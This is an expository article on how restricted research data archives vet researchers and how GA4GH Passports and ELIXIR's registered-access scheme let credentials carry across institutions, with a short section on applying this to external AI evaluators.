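# Portable researcher credentials for access to restricted data, and whether AI evaluators could use one

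## What is checked before access, and why the checks are repeated

A portable researcher credential is a record that one institution issues and others can check, showing that a researcher has passed certain tests of identity or trustworthiness. It matters mostly for restricted data, which archives release only to approved people because of privacy, security or commercial concerns. Each archive normally checks for itself who an applicant is and whether it can trust them, so a researcher who needs data from several archives repeats much of the same vetting. Genomics consortia, social-science archives, the UK's statistical authorities and the European Union have all built schemes that let one body accept part of another's decision. AI developers also vet outsiders who want to test their systems, and a shared credential might spare those testers some repetition.

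This example applies real access rules to a hypothetical geneticist who wants to know whether rare variants affect how people respond to infection. She wants genome sequences from dbGaP, the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). She also wants exomes, the protein-coding part of the genome, from the European Genome-Phenome Archive, and antibody measurements from the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS).

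At dbGaP she files a request that cites each dataset's accession number. According to the data statement of *PP-GWAS*, a genetics paper that used two dbGaP datasets, she attaches a Data Use Certification from her institution and, where it applies, an ethics approval. An NIH committee then decides, typically within several weeks according to *Genetic variants in recurrent euploid pregnancy loss*.

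The exomes come from Solve-RD, a European rare-disease project that keeps its data in the European archive but decides for itself who may use them. She signs the project's agreement, which includes her research proposal and details about her, and sends it to the project's committee. She must also request the dataset through an archive account. The review can take up to eight weeks, according to *Loss-of-function variants in the CAPN1 activator CD99L2 cause X-linked spastic ataxia*.

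The ONS checks the researcher and the project separately. The researcher first applies for accreditation and takes a short free course. She then submits her project to a panel that the UK Statistics Authority set up. If the panel agrees, she works on the data inside the ONS's Secure Research Service. *Identification of undetected SARS-CoV-2 infections by clustering of Nucleocapsid antibody trajectories* describes the procedure for this kind of data.

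The paperwork differs, but each archive checks who she is, whether it can trust her, whether the data's terms permit her project, and whether the place where she will do the analysis is secure. Her identity is the same at all three archives, and presumably so is her trustworthiness. Her project may be permitted for one dataset but not another, because the people in each one consented to different uses. The security of the place depends on whether she downloads the data to her university's machines or works on someone else's.

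### The Five Safes, committees and tiers

Statisticians' standard version of this list is the Five Safes framework. *Five Safes* (Desai, Ritchie and Welpton, 2016) traces it to 2003, when the ONS needed a way to describe its secure laboratory for confidential data. The framework consists of five questions about any proposal. Is this use of the data appropriate (safe projects)? Can the data owner trust the researchers to use it properly (safe people)? Does the data itself carry a risk of disclosure (safe data)? Does the facility limit unauthorised use (safe settings)? Could the published statistics reveal anything about an individual (safe outputs)? Each "safe" is a matter of degree, so an open file on the internet can be acceptable with no check on people if the data's disclosure risk is low enough.

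The assessor should judge each of the five dimensions independently, as far as possible, and then weigh all five together before deciding. Portable credentials require this independence, because if trust in a person depended on the project, nobody could establish it once and reuse it. But since the dimensions must also be weighed together, an archive cannot decide on the credential alone. Desai and colleagues note that an office with a very secure facility can give its researchers minimal training. An archive that sends files to its users lacks that protection, so it may reasonably find that a researcher trusted at the secure facility does not meet its own standard of trust.

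Desai and colleagues sharply criticise the idea of the "good professor", the assumption that job titles and long publication lists identify a safe user. They report a strong perception among data professionals that seniority is a poor guide to trustworthiness and may even count against it, though they more or less concede that this is opinion rather than measurement. More usefully, they report that most breaches by academic users are simple mistakes, and that the next largest group comes from researchers skipping rules they find inconvenient, not from any wish to identify people. If that is right, recent training is a better guide to trustworthiness than rank.

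Computer systems divide the checks differently, into authentication, which confirms that the person signing in is the account holder, and authorisation, which determines what that account may open. *Federated Analysis for Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing* describes portals that authenticate users at sign-in and authorise them according to their privileges. For sensitive data, a data access committee (DAC) commonly decides those privileges. Its members are data stewards who consider requests case by case. *Researcher Identities*, a guide from the standards body Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), lists what these committees have to consider: whether users are who they claim to be, which organisation they belong to, and why they want the data. So a committee whose main expertise is judging research purposes also has to confirm names and employers.

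How much an archive asks depends on the tier in which it places the data. Voisin, Linden and colleagues (2021), in *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions*, distinguish three:

- Open access lets anyone use the data, usually without signing in.
- Registered access admits bona fide researchers, people whom an institution or a qualified peer confirms as genuine, once they have signed in and accepted set terms. Nobody reviews their individual projects.
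- Controlled access requires a committee to approve a request for a named dataset.

A credential about a person can therefore cover nearly all the checks in the registered tier, but only some of those in the controlled tier, where the committee must also review the project.

### Why each archive starts again

The checks are probably repeated because nobody has told the archives to do otherwise. *Standardising Access to Sensitive Data with Machine-Actionable Access Conditions* (van der Meer, Hesam and colleagues, 2026) found that the Netherlands has many independent data holders, each with its own reading of the law, forms and review procedure. Some require a long data use agreement where the law does not. Many datasets have no published access conditions, so applicants cannot prepare for the questions.

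Fear is another reason checks are repeated. Taylor, Pagel and colleagues (2026), in *The Road to Hell Winds On*, an account of getting linked health data in England, suspect that worry about a legal misstep leaves each body "behaving as if it is the only regulator". They write as applicants, and regulators might put it differently. But an archive that relies on another's check will have to explain itself if that check turns out to be wrong, while repeating the check takes only time, most of it the applicant's.

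Contracts also cause delays. *Linking health survey data with health insurance data* reports that the need for every party's signature was a crucial factor in delaying the work in Belgium. The paper calls for a standing accreditation of institutions, which would remove the need for new signatures for each linkage.

One remedy is to have fewer bodies decide on access. Finland set up a single permit authority for health and social data, Findata, following a 2019 law. Van der Meer and colleagues report that waits for data from several sources fell from up to fourteen months to a few months on average. This compares a worst case with an average, so the true gain is probably smaller. Centralising did not end repetition. *The European Health Data Space in communicable diseases surveillance* describes a European pilot in which a Finnish research team already had access to the datasets it needed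 under an earlier COVID-19 mandate. The team still had to obtain a new authorisation to reuse the data, because permission is tied to the purpose and the purpose had changed.

### Three things that can carry over

That case shows that "access" covers at least three separate things that can pass from one institution to another, and some get further than others.

Proof of identity is the easiest check to transfer between institutions. Universities already confirm their staff's identities to outside services. The service receives confirmation that the university has authenticated the user, along with a stated level of assurance, but never sees the password. GA4GH describes this arrangement for searches of biobank data. The confirmation does not indicate whether the user should be trusted.

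A judgement about the person, such as that she is a genuine researcher or has completed a course on confidentiality, matters more and requires more trust from whoever accepts it. An archive that relies on this judgement also accepts the standards of the issuer who vouched for her. The judgement may also be out of date, so the statements in Voisin and colleagues' scheme have expiry dates, and their issuers can revoke them, for instance when a researcher changes institution.

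A committee grants permission to use named data after reading a particular proposal. The researcher can use that permission on any computing service that holds a copy of the dataset, which is useful now that archives place copies in several clouds. The permission does not cover a different dataset at another archive. For that, the other archive would have to accept the first committee's decision in place of its own, an arrangement known as mutual recognition.

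The geneticist's university login could in principle work at all three archives. The NIH could choose to accept her ONS accreditation as evidence that she has had suitable training. Her permission to use the Solve-RD exomes does not give her access to any data at dbGaP.

### How long access takes

Published figures can understate delays. *UK research data resources based on primary care electronic health records* notes that "access times" often cover only the period up to a committee's approval, not the wait for the data itself. Few teams have kept a full record of both, but two recent teams did.

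Taylor and colleagues counted everything for two studies of congenital heart disease. The first, LAUNCHES, linked five national datasets. The second, CHAMPION, reused the linked data, which was already at University College London, and added two more datasets. The team expected the second round to be simpler, but they had to repeat the whole set-up.

| | LAUNCHES | CHAMPION |
|---|---|---|
| Documents for set-up | 39 (345 pages) | 44 (445 pages) |
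| Regulators | 11 | 12 |
| Submissions during set-up | 133 | 143 |
| Documents added later | 75 | 92 |
| Time for one regulator's approval | 4 to 9 months | 1 to 22 months |
| Time to obtain the data | 2.5 years | 1 year 10 months for permission to reuse, then 1 year 6 months for the additional datasets |
| Data charges | £55,650 | £24,456 |

This is one team's experience, and it spanned the pandemic. Some of the delay was unrelated to vetting. Three of nine data extracts arrived with fields or detail missing, and one of those errors caused a delay of a year and five months. Two datasets were transferred during the work to new holders that had no process ready for amendments.

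*Time and cost of linking administrative datasets for outcomes assessment* (Shahbaz, Harding and colleagues, 2025) provides a tidier record, from New Zealand. The team sought government data from eight agencies on 859 people who had consented, and logged each contact as it happened. A decision took between 34 and 452 days from the first enquiry, with a mean of 193. The first data took between 96 and 854 days, with a mean of 304. The team estimated that its logged work took 1,530 minutes, about 25 hours, excluding weekly meetings, legal review of contracts and all later data cleaning. Agency fees, several of them estimates, made up NZ$19,196 of the NZ$20,827 cost. Seven agencies agreed. The Ministry of Social Development refused because it lacked capacity, which a better credential would not have changed.

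*Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* (2014) reports a survey in which 80 respondents who had obtained data from dbGaP recalled how long their first application took, from filling it in to receiving the data. Thirty said less than three months, and another thirty said three to four months. Thirty respondents had applied more than once, and their answers about the latest application did not differ noticeably. The sample is small and the respondents relied on memory, but their answers give no sign that repeat applicants received data faster.

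None of these studies timed the vetting of the person separately from the review of the project. Taylor and colleagues give a time for each regulator, Shahbaz and colleagues divide the wait into before and after approval, and the dbGaP survey collected a single figure. They therefore can't show how many weeks a portable credential would save. The closest evidence comes from the English team, which needed each regulator to approve a minor amendment before it could add a colleague. In LAUNCHES, each minor amendment approval took one to four months, but that figure also includes extensions to the end date. Still, a trusted record about a person should help most when they join an already approved project. Taylor and colleagues propose a cruder solution, in which the study states a maximum number of researchers instead of listing their names.

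### The same questions for AI evaluators

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests an AI system for capabilities, safety or security. Evaluators may want access to a model before its release, while the developer can still act on what they find. They may want a version with reduced safeguards, because when a model refuses a dangerous task, the tester can't tell whether it could have done it. They may also want internal records, such as logs of the model's behaviour in training or use, and unpublished results of the developer's own tests.

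*Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science* (Verhulst and Young, 2022) lists competitive advantage and trade secrets, harm to privacy, and security risks as reasons companies withhold data. A model with its safeguards turned off adds another risk, because it would be as useful to a malicious user as to a tester. A developer therefore has reason to check who the evaluator is and whether they can be trusted, and to decide which tests to allow and whose machines to run them on. Some developers run access programmes for vetted users. An evaluator who wants to compare models from three companies is in much the same position as the geneticist, except that the companies are competitors and have less reason than public archives to share their assessments of an applicant.

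Verhulst and Young list research passports, with GA4GH as their example, among the ways to open up company data for approved uses, although GA4GH's own scheme was developed around biomedical archives. The harder difference is that an AI developer decides whether to allow projects that look for faults in its own product. Desai and colleagues ask what a statistical office should do when a study's findings may be critical of the office itself. Statistical offices face this embarrassment only occasionally, but it is the normal case for an AI developer.

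## GA4GH Passports and Visas

The GA4GH Passport is a standard format that organisations use to share what they have established about a researcher. Each passport is a bundle of visas, which are signed statements about that researcher. A visa might record that she belongs to a university's faculty, or that a committee has let her use a particular dataset. Because software can read the passport, a service that holds a copy of the dataset can act on the committee's decision without writing to the committee.

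GA4GH's Steering Committee approved the standard in October 2019. It has two parts. The Passport specification, since updated to version 1.2.1, defines what a visa contains. The authentication and authorisation infrastructure (AAI) specification, whose version 1.2.0 GA4GH dates to January 2023, defines how services deliver and check visas. Version 1.2 was still current in April 2026, according to *Towards Passport / AAI 2.0* (2026), GA4GH's announcement of a session to plan the next major release.

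### From a committee's decision to the data

Suppose that Solve-RD's committee approves the geneticist's request for its exomes, and that she wants to analyse them on a cloud service that holds a copy. The cloud service took no part in the decision. It needs reliable evidence of what the committee decided and for whom. That evidence reaches it in four steps:

1. The committee records its approval in a database, typically the archive's own. In GA4GH's terms the committee is the source of the statement. It has the authority to make the statement and the duty to keep it correct.
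2. A visa issuer reads the database, puts the approval into the standard format and signs it.
3. A broker logs the geneticist in, often through her university's own login, collects her visas from one or more issuers and bundles them into a passport.
4. A clearinghouse, which guards the data at the cloud service, checks the passport against its own policy and grants or refuses access.

One organisation can fill several of these roles, and a single service could often be both issuer and broker. GA4GH concedes that an organisation that needs only one broker and one issuer may find few benefits over an ordinary login system. The standard is useful mainly when one body decides who gets access and another holds the data.

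The geneticist opens an analysis program, which sends her to the broker to log in. The broker then gives the program an access token, a short piece of text showing that the program is acting for her. In the background, the program exchanges that token for her passport and sends the passport to the clearinghouse with its request for data. The clearinghouse checks the signatures on the visas and, if its policy allows, returns the data. She has to agree to the release of her information before any of this happens. She can later withdraw a standing agreement, but tokens that the broker has already issued may still work.

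By signing a visa, the issuer asserts that it obtained the statement legitimately from the source and did not distort it. A broker that passes on another issuer's visas provides them "as is", in GA4GH's words, and adds no assurance about their quality or authenticity. The clearinghouse therefore can't treat delivery by a reputable broker as an endorsement of their contents.

### What the signature proves

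A visa passes through several computers on its way to the clearinghouse, and any of them could alter it. Each visa is digitally signed so that the clearinghouse can detect changes.

The issuer has two mathematically related keys, a private one it keeps secret and a public one it publishes. To sign a visa, the issuer's software combines the visa's text with the private key to produce a string of characters, the signature. The clearinghouse's software then checks the text and the signature against the public key. The check succeeds only if someone with the private key signed exactly that text. If the geneticist changed one digit of a dataset's number, the check would fail, and she could not produce a new signature without the private key.

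In GA4GH's format, issuers sign visas but do not encrypt them, so any service that receives a passport can read it. GA4GH tells issuers to leave out identity details that an access decision does not require. A visa names the organisation behind a statement, but generally not the official who made it.

The signature check also depends on having the right public key. A visa can include the web address where the clearinghouse will find the key, so a forger could sign a false visa with his own private key, include the address of the matching public key, and pass the check. GA4GH therefore requires the clearinghouse to confirm that it trusts the address for that issuer before fetching anything from it. The clearinghouse can instead obtain the keys beforehand by another trusted route. Either way, the signatures are useful only once someone has decided which issuers to accept.

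A valid signature does not guarantee that a statement is true. If a university wrongly lists a former employee as faculty, the issuer will sign that false statement, and the signature will still pass verification.

### The five types of visa

GA4GH defines five standard types.

| Visa type | What it records | Example of its content |
|---|---|---|
| AffiliationAndRole | The person's role at an institution | faculty@med.stanford.edu |
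| ResearcherStatus | That the person meets a published definition of a researcher | A reference to the paper that defines a bona fide researcher |
| AcceptedTermsAndPolicies | That the person has accepted particular terms | A reference to the paper that sets out the terms |
| ControlledAccessGrants | That a committee has granted the person a named dataset | The dataset's identifier |
| LinkedIdentities | That several accounts belong to the same person | A list of the accounts |

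A clearinghouse can require several types of visa together. Registered access, for example, needs both a ResearcherStatus and an AcceptedTermsAndPolicies visa. For controlled access, Voisin and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a contract between the researcher's institution and the committee's organisation ends her permission if she leaves her job. The clearinghouse can enforce that contract by requiring one visa for the dataset and another for her continuing affiliation. Her institution keeps the affiliation up to date, so the committee does not have to check whether she still works there.

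A ControlledAccessGrants visa identifies a dataset the researcher has been approved to use, and it has no standard place for the research proposal or the committee's reasons. The approval alone is enough for a cloud service with a copy of the data to grant access, but another committee would learn only that the first committee had approved the researcher, not for what project.

Organisations can add their own visa types after coordinating with GA4GH, and clearinghouses must ignore any type they don't support. Even with the standard types, institutions may mean different things by the same term. GA4GH warns that "faculty" may refer to someone who does research, someone who teaches, or someone in education who works with students. A clearinghouse that admits faculty may therefore admit people with rather different roles from different universities.

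### What a visa contains

Six fields do most of the work:

- "value" holds the substance of the statement, such as a role or a dataset's identifier.
- "source" identifies the organisation that made the statement, and can identify one committee within it.
- "by" records who made the statement within that organisation.
- "asserted" gives the time at which the source made it.
- "exp" gives the time at which the visa expires.
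- "conditions", which is optional, lists other visas that must accompany this one for it to count.

The "value" and "source" fields usually look like web addresses, but the clearinghouse must not open them when it makes a decision. It compares them character by character, including capitalization, with the entries in its policy. The addresses should lead to human-readable pages, so that an archive's staff can study the definition of a bona fide researcher, decide whether it is good enough and add the address to their policy.

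The "by" field shows who made the visa's statement and has five possible values. "Self" means the researcher made it about herself, and "peer" means someone of the same status made it for her. "System" means it came from the organisation's computer records. "So" means a signing official, who has formal authority to bind the organisation, and "dac" means a data access committee. An archive could accept a claim to a faculty post if a signing official made it, but reject it if only the researcher did. If a visa lacks the field, its authority is treated as unknown, and any policy that requires a particular value must reject it.

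A visa also records when the issuer produced it, which may be long after the source's decision. For example, an issuer could produce a visa today from an approval that a committee gave last year. A clearinghouse can use the "asserted" field to refuse old decisions even when the visa is new. This check is weaker for some databases because they don't record when a decision was made. GA4GH lets the issuer enter a recent time instead if the database is kept up to date, although it recommends recording something more accurate.

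Conditions can include alternatives. For example, a committee could accept either a faculty post at one named university or a faculty post anywhere, provided a particular organisation has confirmed it. A visa with conditions cannot be used to satisfy another visa's conditions, which prevents endless loops. Clearinghouses that lack the software to evaluate conditions must ignore any visa that includes them. A researcher may therefore be refused access that the visa should have allowed, but nobody gains access through unchecked conditions.

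### Joining one person's accounts

Researchers often have several accounts. Voisin and colleagues give the example of someone with one identity at an archive, another at the cloud service she uses for her work and a third at her home institution. Each visa refers to her by the account its issuer knows. The clearinghouse therefore receives visas that seem to belong to three different people, and it must not simply assume that they are the same person.

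The LinkedIdentities visa lets a clearinghouse combine statements about a researcher that are attached to different accounts. In GA4GH's example, a researcher has account "10001" at one organisation and account "abcd" at another. Her acceptance of the terms for registered access belongs to 10001, while her status as a bona fide researcher belongs to abcd. A broker asks her to log in to both accounts, then issues a visa stating that they belong to the same person, which lets the clearinghouse combine the two statements. Links can also form a chain, with one visa joining accounts A and B and another joining B and C.

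The clearinghouse has to trust whoever made the link. A false link would let two people combine their visas, one supplying proof of a university post and the other a committee's permission.

### A worked example: dataset 432

The Passport specification ends with an invented passport for a researcher at Stanford. Two of its visas matter for access to controlled dataset 432 at the European Genome-Phenome Archive. The specification gives times in seconds since the start of 1970, and the table adds the calendar dates in UTC.

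| Field | Affiliation visa | Dataset visa |
|---|---|---|
| value | faculty@med.stanford.edu | Dataset 432 |
| source | Stanford Medicine | A data access committee at the archive |
| by | Signing official | Data access committee |
| asserted | 1549680000 (9 February 2019) | 1549640000 (8 February 2019) |
| exp | 1581208000 (9 February 2020) | 1581168000 (8 February 2020) |
| conditions | None | A Stanford faculty visa, confirmed by a signing official or by Stanford's computer system |

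Suppose the researcher asks for the dataset at time 1580000300, early on 26 January 2020. The clearinghouse verifies the signatures, finds the condition on the dataset visa, and searches the passport for a visa that meets it. The affiliation visa has the required role and source, and the required kind of official vouched for it, so the condition is met. If the researcher had declared her post herself, or if the visa had described her as a student, the clearinghouse would have ignored the dataset visa.

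Next comes the question of how long she may have access. GA4GH gives clearinghouses two ways to take expiry into account. The fuller one applies this test to each visa:

*current time + length of access requested < the earlier of "exp" and ("asserted" + maximum age)*

The maximum age is an optional limit that the clearinghouse sets on how old a statement may be. Apart from that limit, access must end before "exp". When a decision relies on several visas, the earliest expiry applies. Here that is 1581168000, the expiry of the dataset visa.

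| Length requested | Access would end at | Before the dataset visa expires? | Before the affiliation visa expires? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days | 1581123500 | Yes | Yes | Granted |
| 13 days 18 hours | 1581188300 | No | Yes | Refused |
| 14 days | 1581209900 | No | No | Refused |

The request for 13 days and 18 hours would fail because her permission to use the data would not remain documented for the whole period, although her Stanford post would. The longest request that could succeed is a little under 13 days, 12 hours and 22 minutes.

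Suppose instead that the clearinghouse rejects any statement more than 360 days old. The committee approved the researcher on 8 February 2019, so its approval reaches that limit on 3 February 2020 (timestamp 1580744000, which is 31,104,000 seconds later). Her access would have to end by then, after about eight and a half days, so the clearinghouse would refuse the 13-day request that passed without the limit. Two clearinghouses with different age limits can therefore interpret the same passport correctly and reach different decisions.

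The same passport includes a visa for another dataset, number 710, with no conditions. The specification assumes that the system behind dataset 710 checks the researcher's affiliation separately and withdraws its statement if she leaves. For dataset 432, the clearinghouse checks her affiliation itself every time it evaluates the passport, but for dataset 710 it relies on the source to do so.

### Why access can outlast a change in status

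An issuer can't delete the visas it has signed from other people's computers. If the Stanford researcher resigned on 27 January, the university could stop confirming her post at once, and the next passport she collected would lack the affiliation visa. A passport she had already collected would still contain a validly signed visa that expires on 9 February. A broker can reduce this risk by making the passport expire before the visa does. But if a clearinghouse had already granted her 13 days of access, nothing would automatically prompt it to end that access early.

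Expiry is the minimum safeguard, and every clearinghouse must apply it. How much protection it gives depends on the dates issuers choose. The visas in the Stanford example expire about two weeks after the issuer produced them. Voisin and colleagues print a sample visa, from a European test system, that lasts exactly 365 days. It covers only a test dataset, so it may not reflect normal practice, but it shows how much the standard leaves to the issuer.

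GA4GH describes the expiry time as a cut-off after which the clearinghouse grants no new access. Existing access may continue past that time, since its removal may begin shortly afterwards and take further time to reach every system.

Instead of granting 13 days of access at once, a service can accept a short-lived token, lasting say an hour, and then require a new one. If someone has revoked the researcher's permission by then, the renewal fails. This is the second of GA4GH's two ways to handle expiry, and its test is simpler because the token's life only has to fit within the visa's. Renewal still depends on somebody reporting the change, so it will not help if the university takes a month to update its staff list.

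A clearinghouse can also poll at intervals to check whether the visas are still valid. GA4GH limits each clearinghouse to one poll an hour. If the response includes an updated set of visas, the clearinghouse must use the new set or, if it cannot, treat the permission as revoked. Polling is compulsory for one kind of visa, the visa access token, which is invalid once it is more than an hour old unless polling confirms it.

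But GA4GH has proposed dropping that kind of visa. It wants new systems to use visa document tokens, which an issuer may provide without any revocation process. A service with an access token from the broker can still request up-to-date visas from it, but a service that has received only the passport must rely on expiry dates. The newer design is simpler and makes credentials easier to pass between systems, but it also makes the issuer's choice of expiry date more important.

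None of these methods recovers data that the researcher has already downloaded. Voisin and colleagues observe that once a copy is on her own machines, the data's steward may have only a contract to control it with. They see this as an argument for keeping data in secure environments and analyzing it there. A researcher working in such an environment cannot continue her analysis once her access is revoked.

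### Deciding whom to trust

The standard's main limit is that its two specifications "are not sufficient for defining a trust framework", as its designers, Voisin and colleagues, acknowledge. A trust framework is a set of rules for how brokers and issuers must operate, with some means of checking that they comply. A clearinghouse in Finland can use a passport to verify that a particular issuer signed a statement from Stanford, but not to find out whether Stanford checks its staff carefully or whether the issuer guards its private key.

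GA4GH acknowledges the gap in its specifications but doesn't fill it. It requires a clearinghouse to ignore a visa unless the clearinghouse has "sufficient trust relationships" with the source, the issuer and the broker, or can rely on a trusted service to supply that trust. The specification doesn't define how much trust is sufficient. The AAI specification makes each clearinghouse responsible for assessing the risk of trusting a broker. Voisin and colleagues say that a working framework would need further organisational, technical and operational requirements, along with assessment and certification of the bodies that run brokers and issuers. They think some of these requirements could come from GA4GH's existing security policy, but the parties would have to agree on the details.

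There is a reasonable case for letting archives decide whether to accept other people's judgements. Archives work under different laws and hold data of different sensitivity, and few would adopt a standard that took this decision away from them. Voisin and colleagues present data stewards' control over their own restrictions as a strength of the design, and it probably is one, at least for getting the standard adopted.

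The drawback is that each pair of organisations may have to agree on trust separately. If ten data services each want to accept visas from ten issuers, they face up to a hundred decisions about trust. Under a common framework, each of the twenty organisations could satisfy one set of rules instead. Six years after the standard's approval, GA4GH's *Passports that scale* (2025) listed complex point-to-point trust relationships among the critical barriers to adoption, and said that they undermine the federated vision behind the scheme.

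The gap also limits how much passports can reduce repeated vetting. They give an archive that already wants to rely on another body's decision a secure and convenient way to receive it. But a signature doesn't remove other archives' fear of being blamed for someone else's mistake. They can use it to identify who made the mistake, which may help afterwards, but not to judge beforehand whether a mistake is likely.

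### What later versions changed

The first revisions dealt with a more technical problem, which was how to pass a passport from one system to another. In version 1.0, a passport consisted of an access token and the list of visas that the token could fetch from the broker, so it could not be handed over as a single object. To show a researcher's visas to a clearinghouse, a program had to share the access token, which could carry permissions beyond the visas. The clearinghouse also had to be registered with the broker as a client.

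According to the minutes in GA4GH's *Passports/AAI Technical working Subgroup* (2021), GA4GH reserved the number 1.1 for an experimental release at the NIH and moved its own new ideas into version 1.2. GA4GH's *Changes Between Versions 1.0 and 1.2* explains that version 1.2 made the passport a signed token in its own right. The program keeps the access token between itself and the broker, and sends the clearinghouse only the passport. *Implementation of Privacy and Security for a Genomic Information System* (Llorente and Delgado, 2022) describes the benefit as separating visas from other personal information. The clearinghouse also no longer has to be the broker's client. Older brokers remain compatible because support for the new exchange is optional.

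After these changes, systems still have to trust each other before they can exchange tokens. GA4GH's meeting report *April Connect 2022* (2022) describes the revisions as minor and says that they let "mutually trusting systems" pass signed tokens to each other.

As passports have become more widely used, their size has become another problem. Each visa has its own text and signature, so a researcher with permission for many datasets has a long passport. Programs commonly send passports in the header of a web request, where room is limited, and some no longer fit. Version 1.2 had already allowed a signing method with much shorter signatures, but that doesn't reduce the number of visas. GA4GH's *Passports, visas, and task-specific tokens* (2025) discusses a possible remedy, a token that contains only what one task requires. This would also improve privacy, since a clearinghouse may currently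 receive visas that it doesn't need and has to ignore. The session left open whether a central server or the clearinghouse itself should issue these smaller tokens. If the clearinghouse issues them, the next service to receive one will have to trust the clearinghouse too.

One proposal for version 2.0 would express visas as verifiable credentials, a format for digital statements that people can keep in a wallet app on their own devices. Researchers could then use an identity system that governments are building anyway. Some developers have already put version 1.2 passports inside the European Union's digital identity wallets, though GA4GH's *Data passports and eIDAS* (2026) calls this neither efficient nor necessary. GA4GH's *Verifiable Credentials infrastructure for Passports’ visas use* (2026) says that the feasibility and usefulness of verifiable credentials for visas still need analysis.

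Another proposal would give datasets their own passports. Lawson and Conner's *GA4GH Data Passports* proposes a specification for representing the policies that govern data. Today's visas describe only the researcher, but GA4GH's *Passports for… data and people and agents, oh my!* (2026) suggests that new visas could record data use agreements and restrictions on use. Software could then compare a dataset's terms with a researcher's permissions.

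The 2.0 roadmap also includes passports that carry only an identity, and possibly passports for AI agents. GA4GH gave some example priorities when it announced the planning session in April 2026, but a common trust framework was not among them.

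## ELIXIR's registered access

A GA4GH passport can record that its holder meets a published definition of a researcher, but someone else has to write that definition and decide who meets it. ELIXIR, which connects Europe's national centres for biological data, takes its definition from the papers that proposed registered access, the tier between open and controlled access.

Dyke, Kirby and colleagues (2016) proposed the new tier and its three stages in *Registered access*: authentication, attestation and authorisation. Dyke, Linden and colleagues (2018) then wrote rules detailed enough for pilots, also in *Registered access*. Under these rules, people gain access based on their role, such as researcher or clinician, as they already do for many government and company computer systems.

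Some genomics projects had tried their own versions of registered access. PhenomeCentral, a database for finding patients with very rare disorders, confirmed its users through institutional email addresses, publications and web searches, and let senior colleagues confirm trainees. But these users still had to register separately with other services. Dyke and colleagues wanted one registration to count at many services. They considered a stricter level, "Registered+", for more sensitive data, but settled on a single minimum standard so that registries in Europe and the United States could recognise each other's users. A data holder can still ask for extra promises, but this makes its data harder to combine with other people's.

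### The three stages

In this model, "authentication" covers a person's role as well as her identity, which is broader than its usual meaning in computing. An applicant gives her name, position, institution and work contact details, which a registry can check with a web search or a call to the institution's switchboard. She can then become a bona fide researcher if her institution confirms that she is a researcher, or if a researcher confirmed by his own institution vouches for her. A researcher who relied on vouching cannot vouch for anyone else, so there is never more than one personal recommendation between a user and an institution.

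Clinicians can use a professional licence instead. Anyone who fits none of these routes can ask a data access committee to assess them individually.

Dyke and colleagues also considered publications as evidence, but worried that a publication does little to show whether someone is still active in research, and that some journals publish work of dubious quality.

Vouching is mainly for students and trainees, who may have neither a professional post nor publications. The person vouching must know the applicant and have identified them, and other registered users can see who vouched for whom. The paper's precedent is Debian, a volunteer project that maintains an operating system. An existing Debian member has to meet a newcomer in person and see government photo ID before the newcomer can upload software. Dyke and colleagues ask for less, and they leave open whether a researcher who vouches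 for the wrong person would be liable.

The second stage, attestation, consists of seven promises, which ELIXIR's *Bona fide researcher service* sets out. The researcher declares that she:

- works in biological or health research and will use the data only for that;
- will follow GA4GH's framework for responsible data sharing;
- will obey the ethical and legal rules of her institution and country;
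- will not try to identify anyone in the data without written permission from the provider's institution;
- will keep the data confidential and share it only with authorised people;
- will protect the data and delete every copy once she no longer needs it or her permission ends;
- will use the data only for purposes the provider allows, including any limits set by consent codes, which are standard labels for what participants agreed to.

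Under the last promise, the researcher decides for herself whether her project fits the participants' consent, which would otherwise be a large part of a committee's work. Dyke and colleagues considered making users publish a plain summary of their plans for the data, which would have let others notice a project that didn't fit the consent. They did not require it, but said they might reconsider.

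In the third stage, authorisation, the service decides whether to let her in. It doesn't need her name for this. Dyke and colleagues propose sending it only her status, how she obtained that status, and a code that stands for her.

### How ELIXIR confirms a researcher

ELIXIR opened a common login for its services in November 2016, and its Czech and Finnish members run it. Linden, Prochazka and colleagues (2018) explain in *Common ELIXIR Service for Researcher Authentication and Authorisation* that the login has no passwords of its own. A researcher signs in with an existing account from her university, Google, LinkedIn or ORCID, which gives researchers permanent identifiers. She is supposed to keep one ELIXIR identity for her whole career and update the employer listed on it when she changes jobs.

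Researchers can also get bona fide status through the login. *A report on how the GA4GH researcher ID specifications have been implemented* (Linden, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) describes three routes to it.

| Route | Who confirms her | How it works | Visas she receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| University login | Her university's identity system | The university labels her "faculty" when she signs in, and software does the rest | ResearcherStatus and AffiliationAndRole |
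| University representative | An official with a special role in ELIXIR's system | The official adds her to a group called "faculty at" the university | ResearcherStatus and AffiliationAndRole |
| Vouching | A researcher who has used one of the other two routes | She names him in an online application, and he approves it | ResearcherStatus only |

ELIXIR prefers the first route because it is automatic and the university's records should be up to date. The second exists because many universities do not pass on the label. Some hesitate to send their staff's personal data abroad, so a researcher can be unable to use the automatic route for reasons unrelated to her.

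Vouching produces a weaker credential because a vouched researcher has no visa for her affiliation. She therefore could not use a dataset permission that depends on a faculty post, like the one for dataset 432 in GA4GH's example.

In 2018 Linden and colleagues wrote that researchers could also qualify by matching their ELIXIR identity to at least one paper in a European publications archive. Dyke and colleagues distrusted this kind of evidence, and the 2021 report no longer includes this option.

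Once ELIXIR has confirmed the researcher's status, it invites her to join a group whose application form lists the seven promises. She becomes a member as soon as she submits the form, without review, and members receive an AcceptedTermsAndPolicies visa.

A service in the registered tier needs two visas: ResearcherStatus, which confirms a researcher's role, and AcceptedTermsAndPolicies, which records their promises about the data. Both visas refer to Dyke and colleagues' 2018 paper.

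A researcher's status from a university lasts twelve months, after which she has to sign in through the university again or have its representative renew it. Her affiliation visa shows the role the university reported when she last signed in through it. If she leaves research the next day and signs in with Google from then on, that visa could stay valid for almost a year. Dyke and colleagues consider finding such accounts a crucial part of the system, and want registries to show that they withdraw status promptly. The European Genome-Phenome Archive is stricter about permission to use datasets. Its sample visa in the 2021 report expires after one hour, and ELIXIR fetches a new one when a service requests one.

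### What the status opens

The main use of bona fide status has been in Beacons, which are search services for genetic variants. The simplest kind lets anyone check whether a collection contains a particular variant, without releasing anybody's sequence. Bona fide researchers can get more detail, such as how common the variant is or whether it occurs in people with a certain disease. This detail is not open to everyone because it could reveal something about the people who gave the samples.

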